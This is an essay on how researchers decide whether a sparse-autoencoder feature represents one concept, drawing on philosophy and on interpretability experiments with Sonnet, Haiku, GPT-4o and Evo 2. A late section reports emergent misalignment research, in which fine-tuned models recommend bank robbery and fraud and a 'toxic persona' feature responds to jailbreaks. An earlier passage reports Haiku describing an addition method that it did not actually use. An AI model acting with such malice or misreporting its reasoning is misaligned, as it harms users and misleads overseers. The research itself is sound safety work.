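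**Categories without a defining property.** Requiring a single property F may also be too strict. A biological species has no set of traits that all its members share and nothing else has. Richard Boyd argued that many natural categories are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because of some causal mechanism. For a species, the main mechanism is interbreeding. An animal can lack several typical traits and still belong to the species.

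On Boyd's view, a feature could represent one concept even if its triggers could only be described as a long list joined by "or", provided there is some reason that the properties go together. Without that condition, the standard is too easy to meet. For example, suppose one striped card is green and black, another is black and red, and a third is red and green. Any two cards share a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Goodman called this the difficulty of imperfect community. Similarly, a researcher who compared a feature's example passages two at a time could find a resemblance in every pair even if nothing united the whole set.

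Khalidi accepts the emphasis on causes but doubts that every natural category has one mechanism behind it. The traits of a larva, for example, help it survive to become an adult, which produces more larvae with those traits. This is a cycle of causes rather than a single mechanism producing all the traits. Khalidi prefers a looser rule, under which natural categories are those that appear in correct causal generalisations. Neither account helps much when nobody knows why a feature's triggers go together, as with a cradle, a bus and a fire escape before anyone noticed that all three have rails.

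### New cases and near misses

If a feature represents ways past an obstacle, it should also fire on cable cars and mountain passes, which were not in the original list. It should not fire on near misses, such as a houseboat that never leaves its mooring or a mine tunnel that ends in solid rock.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used jade to show how such a test can mislead. "Jade" is the name of two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different chemical structures. Suppose every sample of jade ever tested was green, but all the samples turn out to be jadeite. They would support the claim that jadeite is green but would not be evidence about nephrite. Similarly, a hundred new ferries test only whether the feature fires on ferries. The new cases have to include tunnels, and preferably things that are neither ferries nor tunnels.

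Jade was an example in a larger dispute about whether a category can cover physically different things. *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (Kim, 1992) discusses the view that pain has one physical basis in humans, another in reptiles and perhaps another in Martians. The philosopher Jerry Fodor rejected the idea that the physical basis of pain is therefore the human state or the reptile state or the Martian state, because a list of unlike kinds joined by "or" is not itself a kind. Kim went further and concluded that if pain really is this varied, it is not a proper scientific category either.

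*Emergence Unscathed* rejects Kim's conclusion. Even jade is a mixed case, since both minerals called jade are tough enough to carve into fine ornaments. A carver can make sound generalisations about jade that would be useless to a chemist. If a model combined two unlike things because they had the same consequences for the next word, that grouping could support sound generalisations in the same way.

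Geometry can also make a test of new cases too easy. In an SAE like the one applied to Sonnet, a feature fires when a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold. If the sum is 4 above the threshold for a ferry and 2 above it for a tunnel, it must be 3 above for activations exactly halfway between them. So a new case that lies between ferries and tunnels in activation space will always activate the feature, whether or not the model represents "a way past an obstacle" as a concept. This doesn't hold for TopK SAEs, where a feature can exceed the threshold and still not fire because other features have larger values.

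Zhang and colleagues also define a stricter standard, "separation", which requires the feature to fire on every instance of a concept and on nothing else in the data. They prove that a single feature of the Sonnet kind can meet this standard only if no blend of instances coincides with a blend of non-instances. The model might therefore have a concept that no single feature can pick out. Separation also doesn't determine how the feature would respond to activations unlike any in the data, so passing the test on one collection of text is limited evidence about unfamiliar cases.

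If a feature fails the test, it might mix several concepts, or the researcher might have misdescribed the one concept it represents. For example, if the transit feature fired on the dead-end mine tunnel, it might represent "passage" instead of "a way past an obstacle". The researcher would have to revise F and test again with different near misses. Biologists made a similar revision when they stopped defining vertebrates as animals with a backbone and defined them by common descent, so the group now includes some animals without a backbone.

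Some alternatives can't be tested with ordinary text. Goodman described a case in which green appears only on cards that also have black on them, so comparing the cards never isolates green. Similarly, if every crossing in the available text were also a place where traffic slows down, no selection of passages could show which of the two the feature tracks. Researchers would have to write unusual passages that separate them. They can do this for every rival property they think of, but, as grue illustrates, there will always be others they haven't considered.

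### Using the property in the same way

The phrase "in the same way" needs a more precise meaning. No competent model treats ferries and tunnels exactly alike, since ferries can sink and tunnels can flood, but a model will treat almost any two nouns alike for some grammatical purposes.

One option is to look only at what the feature itself contributes. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) argue that an interpretable feature must be understandable without reference to the other active features, a property they call "independent additivity". If raising the transit feature made the model more likely to mention getting to the other side in both ferry and tunnel passages, the feature would have the same use in each. The case for a single concept would be weaker if the feature encouraged sailing vocabulary in ferry passages and digging vocabulary in tunnel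 passages, because its effect would then depend on the other active features.

Removing a feature can produce misleading results. Williams and colleagues cite Harding's argument about Iterative Null Space Projection, a method that repeatedly removes the directions from which a simple classifier can read a property. Harding argues that the method can't distinguish the property a researcher has in mind from another that accompanies it. If removing "a way past an obstacle" also removes "water", a change in the model's answers about ferries might come from the loss of "water".

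Whether two uses count as the same also depends on the task. John Stuart Mill observed in the nineteenth century that a geologist sorts fossils by period while a zoologist sorts them by family, and both have good reasons. A model might use one feature for ferries and tunnels when it plans a route, but separate features when it estimates construction costs. So a researcher can say whether two things are one concept to a model only for a particular use. The experiments on Sonnet's code error feature, for example, concern how the model handles faulty code.

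### One general meaning or two

Linguists have a similar problem when deciding whether a word has one meaning or several. "Aunt" has one general meaning that covers both a mother's sister and a father's sister, while "bank" has two meanings. Zwicky and Sadock's *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them* collects tests for telling these cases apart.

In the contradiction test, a speaker applies a word to something and also denies that it applies. "That bank isn't a bank" could be true of a riverbank, but "she is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" is a contradiction.

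An identity test applies one occurrence of an expression to two things. "Morton tossed down his lunch" can mean that Morton ate it quickly or threw it on the ground. But "Morton and Oliver tossed down their lunches" can't normally mean that one ate his lunch and the other threw his. If "tossed down" had a single general meaning that covered both actions, the sentence could mean that.

In a neural network, the counterpart would be a single later computation that receives the feature's activation from both kinds of passage. If that computation gives sensible results for both knives and forks, the faceted cutlery neuron is more like "aunt". If the network has to distinguish knives from forks before it can use the activation at all, the neuron is more like "bank".

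Identity tests are inconclusive when one meaning of a word includes the other. "Dog" can mean any canine or only a male one. Suppose someone says "I saw a dog, and so did Harold", and one of the animals was female. The sentence is still true if "dog" has its general meaning both times, so it can't show whether the word could also have a different meaning each time. Zwicky and Sadock expect this problem to affect nearly all tests based on syntax, though the contradiction test can still help. The transit feature could raise the same problem. Every bridge is a crossing, so any use of the feature that suits crossings in general will also suit bridges, and successful use on bridges can't show which of the two the feature represents.

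A normal-sounding sentence is also weak evidence that a word has a single meaning. *Ambiguity and Zeugma* (2018) argues that ambiguous words often fail to produce the oddness that identity tests rely on. Small changes in wording matter too. "Judy's dissertation is thought provoking and yellowed with age" sounds odd because "dissertation" refers to both the content and the paper it is printed on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the oddness largely disappears in "still thought provoking although yellowed with age".

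**Evidence from other languages.** To test whether a word is ambiguous, Saul Kripke suggested checking whether other languages use separate words for its supposed senses. If many unrelated languages used one word for both riverbanks and lenders, that would be a strange coincidence unless people saw something in common between them. But separate words in another language don't show that an English word is ambiguous. Croatian has *stric* for a father's brother and *ujak* for a mother's brother, and the English word "uncle" still isn't ambiguous. Zwicky and Sadock point out that when some languages mark a distinction, the English word may be ambiguous or may leave the distinction unspecified. A feature that spans several categories is therefore less puzzling if some language has a single word for them, but the word doesn't show how the model uses the feature.

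### Comparing description lengths

Under another criterion, A and B are one concept if describing them together takes fewer bits than describing them separately, whether or not they seem related.

Suppose that ten yes-or-no facts describe how a model handles ferries, and the same ten questions apply to tunnels. Each answer takes one bit, so two separate descriptions take 20. A joint description gives the ten answers for ferries and then lists the exceptions for tunnels. Stating the number of exceptions, which can be anything from 0 to 10, takes log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. Identifying *k* exceptions takes the logarithm of the number of ways to choose them:

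$$\text{joint length} = 10 + \log_2 11 + \log_2 \binom{10}{k}$$

| Answers that differ | Joint description (bits) | Separate descriptions (bits) | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5 | 20 | Joint |
| 1 | 16.8 | 20 | Joint |
| 2 | 19.0 | 20 | Joint |
| 3 | 20.4 | 20 | Separate |
| 5 | 21.4 | 20 | Separate |
| 10 | 13.5 | 20 | Joint |

Ferries and tunnels count as one concept if they differ in at most two answers. Surprisingly, things that differ in every answer also have a short joint description, as the bottom row shows. This may be reasonable for hot and cold, which are opposite ends of one scale, but it means that a short description can reflect any regular relationship, not only similarity.

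The result also depends on which ten questions someone asks, which is Goodman's problem again. Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, but that amount could easily be larger than the one bit that separates the alternatives when two answers differ.

**Description length for SAEs.** Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the idea to whole dictionaries. They treat an SAE as a code for sending a model's activations to someone else, who already has the decoder or receives it once. For each token, the sender has to say which features are active and how strongly. With $L_0$ active features out of *D*, and *B* bits for each strength, the length is at most about

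$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

An SAE for GPT-2 with 65 of its 25,000 features active needs about 1,405 bits per token, using 7 bits for each active feature's strength. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly, also at 7 bits each, would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one feature for every possible 128-token text would only ever have one feature active. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but their formula gives about 2,006. They seem to have multiplied by 7 instead of adding it. The SAE still has the shortest code, but the comparison favours it because it recovers only 93% of the variance, while the other two methods lose nothing.

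Unlike sparsity, description length gives a reason to stop splitting features, because identifying each feature takes more bits when the dictionary is larger. In a test on images of handwritten digits, which compared SAEs with the same reconstruction error, the shortest description came from features that resembled pen strokes and could appear in several digits. Sparser SAEs had features that looked like whole digits, while denser ones had small fragments.

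The same method can show when a combination deserves its own feature. If a feature is active on a share *p* of inputs, reporting whether it is active takes an average of

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits with an efficient code. Suppose A and B are each present in 10% of inputs. An SAE could have two features, "A" and "B", or three, "A only", "B only" and "both". Ignoring activation strengths, the costs are as follows:

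| A and B occur together in | Bits, two features | Bits, three features | Average active, two features | Average active, three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (as expected by chance) | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 8% of inputs | 0.938 | 0.685 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Using three features is always sparser, but it shortens the description only when A and B occur together often enough. For example, it would make sense to give "blue square" its own feature if most blue things were square and most squares were blue.

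Spanning features usually raise a different question, because ferries and wormholes seldom appear in the same passage. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a closer example, in which an ordinary SAE might have one feature for birds and another for all other animals. They show that it always takes fewer bits to report first whether there is an animal and then, only if there is, whether it is a bird.

That saving is not good evidence that birds and other animals are one concept, because it depends only on the fact that nothing belongs to both groups. By this measure, any two things that never occur together would belong to one concept, however unrelated they were. Suppose that 10% of photographs show a cat, 10% show a car and none show both. Reporting separately whether each photograph shows a cat and whether it shows a car takes 0.938 bits per photograph. Reporting whether it shows either one and,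 if so, which one takes 0.922 bits.

The ferry and tunnel calculation avoids this problem because it compares what the model does with each, not just when each occurs. However, it requires experiments to find the ten answers.

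## Experiments that test for a shared abstraction

Researchers have combined near-miss tests with steering for only a few features so far, mostly ones whose concepts are easy to state exactly.

### Errors in code

Templeton and colleagues looked for sophisticated features in how Sonnet handles code, where correctness is usually clear. They gave the model a Python function that should add `left` and `right` but misspells the second name as "rihgt". One feature fired almost continuously from the misspelling onwards.

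Many labels fit that single observation, so the team tried to rule them out:

| Possible label | Test | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python bugs | The same misspelling in C and Scheme, two other programming languages | Fires | Not specific to Python |
| Typos | "Turn rihgt" in English walking directions | Silent | Not a general typo detector |
| Typos in code | Dividing 1 by 0, and telling a function to repeat a message −1 times | Fires on both | Not limited to spelling |

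The walking directions are the most informative test because they contain the same misspelled word, "rihgt", so a feature for those letters would have fired there too.

The feature also fired on code that writes past the end of a list, adds text to a number, or asserts that 1 equals 2. Templeton and colleagues conclude that it represents a broad variety of errors in code. They haven't shown that it covers every kind of error, and they suspect that many other features represent particular kinds.

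Another possible label, which the table doesn't address, is "an error message is about to appear", since most of these mistakes would produce one. The request to repeat a message −1 times is some evidence against this label because Python prints nothing in that case, although Sonnet might wrongly predict an error message. Testing the feature on correct code that raises an error on purpose would help distinguish the two labels.

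The team then steered the feature. When they fixed it at three times its maximum on a correct version of the adding function, Sonnet produced an error message claiming that Python can't add two integers. The invented error was about data types, not spelling, which fits the broad label. When they fixed the feature at −5 times its maximum on the misspelled version, Sonnet printed 3, the answer that correct code would give for 1 and 2. When they also added an extra prompt symbol at the end, Sonnet rewrote the function without the misspelling, though this depended on the details of the prompt.

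If the feature merely predicted error messages, that could explain the invented message and the answer 3, but it would be harder to explain why Sonnet corrected the code. All these steering examples use the same adding function, though. To show that Sonnet uses the feature in the same way for different errors, the team would also need to suppress the feature on other examples, such as the division by zero.

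### Functions that add

Another Sonnet feature fires on the names of functions that perform addition. It fires on `bar` if the code defines `bar` to add two numbers, but not if `bar` multiplies them. The name alone therefore can't be the trigger, but a nearby plus sign could be.

Templeton and colleagues ruled this out with two programs that differ by one letter. Both define `foo`, which adds, and `goo`, which multiplies, but `bar` calls `foo` in one program and `goo` in the other. The feature fired on `bar` only when `bar` called `foo`. Both programs contain the same plus sign, and it is outside the definition of `bar`, so the feature was responding to what `bar` does.

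When Sonnet had to run code that included an adding function, this feature was among the ten with the highest estimated contribution to the output. The team also fixed the feature at five times its maximum activation while Sonnet worked out the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Sonnet answered 3 instead of 2 and said that the function returns the sum. The feature can therefore change which operation Sonnet carries out, so it is not merely a by-product of addition.

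Changing one letter and nothing else is an unusually clean test. The transit feature would be hard to test this way, because replacing a working ferry with a permanently moored houseboat also changes the vocabulary, the likely setting and much else.

### Hidden sums in tables and citations

The best evidence for a shared abstraction comes from a feature whose example passages look unrelated. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, adds two numbers. The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. This relative of the SAE learns to reproduce what the model's neuron layers compute instead of reconstructing a single set of activations.

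To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other computes the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they produce 95. One feature in the second path works like an entry in a memorised addition table, firing when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

The team could map the feature's response to ordinary sums completely by running all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. In 200 of these, one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Their answers end in 5, but so do the answers to other sums, such as 7 + 8, which has a different entry in the addition table. Someone who looked only at the answers might therefore mislabel the feature "numbers ending in 5".

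The same feature also fired in ordinary documents:

| Text | What comes next | Hidden sum |
|---|---|---|
| A table of astronomical measurements | The minute when a measurement ends | Minute 6 + about 39 minutes = minute 45 |
| A table of business costs | $35,820 | About 26 thousand + 9 thousand = 35 thousand |
| A citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* | The year 1995 | 1959, the year before the journal began, + 36 = 1995 |

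A reader who saw only the passages would probably call this feature polysemantic, or label it "numbers in technical documents". The hidden sums suggest a much more specific property, but finding them after the fact is weak evidence, because a table full of digits is likely to have a 6 and a 9 near any number that ends in 5. The cost example also fits the pattern only loosely. Lindsey and colleagues describe an increase of $8,970 from $26,880, which would give $35,850, not the $35,820 in the table. The example involves adding 6 and 9 only if the increase is rounded to $9,000.

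An intervention on the *Polymer* citation provides much stronger evidence. Suppressing the feature changed the predicted year, mostly through its effect on later features. The team then replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9. Since 9 + 9 = 18, the year should end in 8, and Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. If the original feature represented journal citations, we would have no reason to expect this replacement to produce an 8. The result is good evidence that Haiku uses the same addition table for sums and citations. The team did not report the same intervention for the astronomical or cost tables.

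Haiku correctly completes `(4 + 5) * 3 ==` with 27. Its features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering 9, as they would if the problem were only `4 + 5`. But when other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the same features also help the model use 9 as an intermediate result. Researchers who measured only the probability of the answer "9" might conclude that the model uses these features differently in the two problems, even though the features supply the sum of 4 and 5 in both. It is therefore easier to judge whether a model uses a feature "in the same way" from the next step of the computation than from the final answer.

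Asking a model how it reached an answer can't replace tracing the computation. When the team asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1, but the team found no sign that it had used this method.

The *Polymer* experiment is an example of a more general test, in which researchers replace one thing's features with another's and check whether the rest of the computation still works. Haiku correctly gives Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced its Texas features with California features, it answered Sacramento. The replacements that had to be applied more strongly involved places that were not US states. The team suggests that the features for these places fit less naturally into the computation.

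The strength a swap needs could indicate how similarly the model treats two things, so the test can provide more than a yes or no. In another experiment, the team took features for "hot" from an English prompt and used them to replace those for "small" in English, French and Chinese prompts that asked for an opposite. Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language each time, so the features can't represent only the English word.

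### Eyes in prose, code and keyboard art

A feature can also span different ways of depicting the same thing. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a Haiku 3.5 feature that fires on prose about eyes in several languages. It also fires on the eyes of smiley faces drawn with keyboard characters (ASCII art) or in SVG, a text format that lists a picture's shapes. The researchers had removed all comments and descriptions from the pictures, so the feature couldn't be responding to the word "eye" there.

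The feature's response to a symbol or shape depended on what came before it. An @ sign on its own didn't activate the feature, but two @ signs did when they followed an underscore and slashes that formed the top of a head. In SVG code, a circle activated it only after a larger circle had established the face. When the researchers moved the eyes ahead of the face in the file, the activation disappeared. This would be expected in a model that processes text from left to right, because nothing before the eyes indicates that they belong to a face.

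The researchers then used features from a more advanced model, Sonnet 4.5, to study a drawing of a dog. The features for eyes, mouths and noses fired on both the dog's SVG code and the ASCII face. The strongest activations were in the right places, but the eye feature also fired on the ears and nose. When the researchers moved the code for the mouth and tail curves away from the code for the eyes, the mouth feature fired most strongly on the dog's red collar.

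These mistakes leave it unclear exactly what the features represent. The eye feature might represent eyes and sometimes activate on the wrong shape, or it might represent something broader, such as "a small part of a face". Anthropic favours the idea that the model is uncertain about what each shape depicts. Testing the feature on an accurate drawing of a face with a nose but no eyes would help to distinguish between these explanations.

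Steering provided evidence that some features can affect drawings as well as prose. The researchers chose features by their activity on ordinary sentences, then asked the model to draw an SVG in the style of a smiley face. Suppressing a "say smile" feature straightened the mouth at intermediate strengths, and stronger suppression produced a frown. Suppressing the same feature also turned an ASCII smile into a frown. Amplifying a "say cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle.

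However, the researchers call "say smile" a motor feature, meaning one that makes particular words more likely to come next. Motor features worked better for steering than perceptual features, which respond to a concept in the input. The steering results therefore don't show how the model uses the eye feature. Anthropic describes all of this work as preliminary and asks readers to treat it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

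### The limits of steering

Most of these interventions push features well beyond their normal range. Feature activations in Sonnet's SAE can't be negative, so a value of −5 times the maximum never occurs naturally. In the best-known example, Templeton and colleagues fixed a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum, and Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature is related to the bridge, but it is weak evidence of what the feature does at normal levels, such as when someone asks for directions in San Francisco.

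Lindsey and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to make Haiku give a synonym instead of an opposite. They raised the relevant features to six times their normal activation, which they call an "unnatural strength". The intervention started to work at about four times normal in all three languages they tested. This may be because a model spreads a concept over several features, so a researcher who changes only some of them has to overcome the rest.

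Even strong steering can fail. Haiku's features for unfamiliar names seem to help it decline questions about people it knows nothing about. The team activated these features while asking about the basketball player Michael Jordan, but Haiku did not decline. They also found that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes.

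The effect of steering also depends on the token at which researchers apply it. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were active at the line break before the second line. Changing them there changed the second line's last word. Steering at any other token had no effect, so a researcher who tried only those tokens would have wrongly concluded that the features did nothing.

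These problems are worse for spanning features because the second category often appears only among weak activations. Templeton and colleagues note that the strongest activations have the most effect on behaviour. They also found that rounding weak activations to zero can make features more specific without worsening the reconstruction much. If the transit feature's response to through-holes could be rounded to zero with little effect on the reconstruction, steering the feature at five times its maximum would reveal very little about how Sonnet handles through-holes.

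### Features that track a property but have no effect

A feature can closely match a property even though changing the feature has no effect. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, using small language models trained on artificial languages whose rules they knew exactly.

In one language, arithmetic operators come before the expressions they apply to, so after an operator that takes two expressions, the model has to produce both to complete the sequence. One SAE feature fired when exactly one more expression was needed. It looked like part of a counter, so fixing it at a high value should have made the model stop after one more expression.

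The researchers fixed the feature at its maximum, at zero and at minus its maximum. In their examples, the prompts needed four, one, two and eight more expressions, and the model produced the correct number every time. In a simplified version of English, they found a feature that fired only on adjectives. Steering it across the same range had essentially no effect on the mix of parts of speech in the output or on how often the output was grammatical.

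Menon and colleagues never raised a feature above its normal maximum, while the Sonnet experiments used several times the maximum. The features Menon and colleagues tested might have had an effect at higher values. But a model ordinarily works within the normal range, and there the counter feature was only a correlate.

They tried to solve the problem by adding a term to the SAE's training loss. Apart from a constant factor, it is

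$$\big|\,g(\lambda \mathbf{l}_1 + (1-\lambda)\mathbf{l}_2) - \lambda g(\mathbf{l}_1) - (1-\lambda)g(\mathbf{l}_2)\,\big|^2$$

Here $\mathbf{l}_1$ and $\mathbf{l}_2$ are the lists of feature activations at two similar tokens, $g$ turns such a list into the model's scores for the next token, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The term is small if blending the two lists blends the scores in the same proportions.

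With this change, steering the adjective feature altered the mix of parts of speech as predicted. However, the output became much less grammatical as soon as the mix changed significantly. The method found such features only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, the parts of speech whose possible next words don't depend on their position in the sentence. It found none in the other artificial languages. The added term rewards features with simple, direct effects on the output, so it could work against a feature like Haiku's 4 + 5, whose effect depends on whether a multiplication follows.

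A feature may also seem to have no effect because other features carry the same information. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that are easy to label correctly because they respond to a single word and its variants. In 178 of the 208 layers they tested, across seven combinations of model and SAE, deleting these features lowered the model's score for the word significantly more than deleting comparable features did.

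The size of the effect depended on the SAE. For the language model Gemma 3 1B, deletions had a significant effect in 18 of 25 layers with one family of SAEs, but in only 9 of 26 with another. When the researchers read the model's predictions from the same layer as the deletion, the word stayed near its previous rank for 68% of the deleted features in the first family and 91% in the second. For a third family, LlamaScope, the figure was 96% to 98%. But the causal tests used LlamaScope only on Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model, so that difference may come from the models and not the SAEs.

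Deleting features in early layers mainly disrupted the layers that followed, while deleting them in late layers changed the output more directly. An experiment that measures only the output could therefore underestimate the role of an early feature. A failed deletion test also doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, since this SAE may have divided the concept among several features.

### Evidence from the weights

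Researchers can also investigate what a feature does without collecting any passages. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare each feature's weights with the weights of the model around it. For feature *i*, with decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, they calculate

$$\text{output scores} = \mathrm{norm}(\mathbf{d}_i)\,\mathbf{U}$$

where "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before its final step and $\mathbf{U}$ is the matrix that turns activations into a score for every token. The result estimates which tokens the feature directly makes more likely. A similar calculation with the encoder weights estimates which input tokens activate it.

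Liu and Deng count a feature as "semantic" if its top tokens have similar spellings, the model represents them similarly, and the scores are concentrated on a few tokens. By this standard, 24% of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B are semantic. One such feature promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "coldest". These percentages depend heavily on the chosen thresholds. A feature that fails the test may still represent a concept. The spelling requirement would count against many spanning features, since words like "ferry", "tunnel" and "bridge" are spelled differently.

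The predictions held up when Liu and Deng removed features from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In 88% to 100% of the comparisons, depending on the model and layer, removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable feature that had failed the test. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the others.

The weights can also reveal roles that no list of tokens would show. Language models use attention to move information between tokens. The model compares each token's "query" with other tokens' "keys" to determine how much information to take from each. Liu and Deng found features that strongly affect this comparison in the next layer. Removing a feature with a specialised effect on queries changed the relevant attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparable feature. For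 features with a specialised effect on keys, the median was 9 to 37 times.

This evidence has an important gap for spanning features, because the transit feature adds the same direction to Sonnet's activations whether the passage is about ferries or tunnels. Its direct effect on the output tokens is therefore the same in both, apart from rescaling. The same would be true of a direction that mixed unrelated categories, such as cats and cars, so this sameness is not evidence of a shared abstraction. Any difference in the feature's effect would arise in later layers, where the effect depends on the rest of the passage.

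## Groupings that were new to humans

Researchers already had the concepts of a coding error, addition and an eye before they looked for them inside a model. But sometimes a model links things that nobody expected to go together. A surprising link may or may not be real, so researchers have to check it against something other than their own intuition.

### From insecure code to bank robbery

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for Python code, answered with code that had security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment.

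Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the effect isn't limited to training on code. They generated questions in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. They then asked 44 unrelated questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. All of the incorrect datasets and none of the correct ones produced misalignment. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

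The same thing happened when Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini by rewarding wrong answers. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than thousands of written examples, so they suspect that the training draws on a representation the model already has. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona".

To look for that representation, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's middle layer. They picked 1,000 features whose average activity on the 44 questions had risen after fine-tuning and steered GPT-4o with each of them. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment with no more than 10% of the answers incoherent. The strongest was feature 10, which they named "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the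 fine-tuned models. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

Feature 10 became more active before misaligned answers appeared. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the feature's activity rose substantially at 5% bad data. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

The repair experiments provide some of the best evidence that the model connects these subjects. Wang and colleagues took a model that insecure code had made misaligned and trained it on correct answers. Only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned after 35 training steps on secure code, and 0.5% after 35 steps on correct health advice. Health advice would be unlikely to undo the effects of insecure code if the model handled the two subjects separately. The model repaired with health advice was still more likely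 to write insecure code, though, so training on insecure code is linked to the general malice, but the coding habit is partly separate from it.

Other teams have reproduced the behaviour. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues found it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. Some models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. These results confirm that narrow training can generalise to broad malice, but they do not confirm the interpretation of feature 10, which comes from one SAE on one model.

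### What the "toxic persona" feature represents

The passages that most activate feature 10 are mostly toxic speech by morally questionable characters. The feature also activates strongly on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play a persona. Wang and colleagues therefore interpret it as a simulated character with consistent traits. They suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with the rest of their behaviour.

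On this account, the concept of a villain was familiar, and only its role was a surprise. People already knew that a villain who sabotages your brakes might also recommend robbing a bank, but researchers had described the training data as "insecure code" or "wrong car advice", without mentioning a character.

Feature 10 could also be labeled "toxic language". When steered, GPT-4o answers like a comically evil character, which would be expected whether the feature represents villains or the way they talk. Researchers could test this by comparing how the feature activates on a passage about a bad character who speaks politely, such as a courteous poisoner, and on a news report that quotes abuse. The word "persona" would be wrong if the feature activated on the report but not on the poisoner.

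The idea that feature 10 represents bad answers in general is easier to rule out, because steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors. This result also counts against the explanation that Wang and colleagues prefer, which is that training on wrong answers strengthens the toxic character because that character makes wrong answers more likely. If so, strengthening the character should produce wrong answers. Feature 31, labeled "sarcasm/satire", does produce them.

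Several features are probably involved. Advice that was obviously wrong tended to activate features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. The fine-tuned models also misbehaved in different ways, and none of their patterns of misbehavior matched the effect of any single feature. The ten features point in more similar directions than random features do, so a smaller dictionary might have merged some of them into one feature for bad characters.

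Researchers also disagree about what lies behind the character. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) contrasts two views set out by Marks, Lindsey and Olah. On the first, training selects and refines one of the many personas a model can simulate, and that persona's traits explain the model's behaviour. On the second, the underlying model is itself an agent that merely plays the persona. Feature 10 could represent a role on either view, so finding it doesn't favour one over the other.

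### Viral DNA and CRISPR

Researchers can check a model's groupings more firmly in biology, where they can compare them with what is known about real organisms. Evo 2 was trained to predict DNA sequences one base (letter) at a time, without labels saying what the sequences do. Its developers trained an SAE with 32,768 features on one layer and searched for a feature that responds to prophages. A prophage is the DNA of a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, inserted into a bacterium's genome. The developers compared each feature's average activity in prophages and in the surrounding DNA, using stretches of 100 bacterial genomes, and chose the feature with the largest difference.

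Feature 19746 also fired on CRISPR arrays, which are a bacterium's record of past infections. An array is a series of short sequences called spacers, many of them copied from phages, separated by a repeated sequence. A prophage can be tens of thousands of bases long and contain many genes, while a spacer is only a few dozen bases long, so the two have little in common apart from coming from phages.

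Evo 2 might have memorised phage sequences and recognised them in the spacers. Alternatively, it might have learned to expect phage DNA at that position in an array. The developers altered an array from the bacterium *E. coli* to find out:

| Spacers | Repeats | Activity on the spacers |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | Natural | Unchanged |
| Natural | All replaced with the same scrambled sequence | Lost on the first two spacers |
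| Natural | Each replaced with a different scrambled sequence | Normal pattern lost |

The feature depended on the repeats rather than on recognising phage sequences, since scrambling the spacers did not silence it. The middle row suggests that the particular repeat doesn't matter much, because the feature became active once the made-up repeat had occurred a few times. This is a sensible way to recognise a CRISPR array, because different bacteria have different repeats.

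The developers conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with phages. That fits the results, but the feature also fired on scrambled spacers, which didn't come from any organism or virus, so it can't be tracking where DNA actually came from. It might represent "probably from a phage" or, more broadly, "probably from outside this genome". Bacteria also acquire DNA in other ways, and some spacers come from sources other than phages. A feature that represented "foreign DNA" would fire on both prophages and spacers. Testing the feature on inserted DNA unrelated to phages, and on evenly spaced repeats that aren't part of a CRISPR system, would help determine what it represents.

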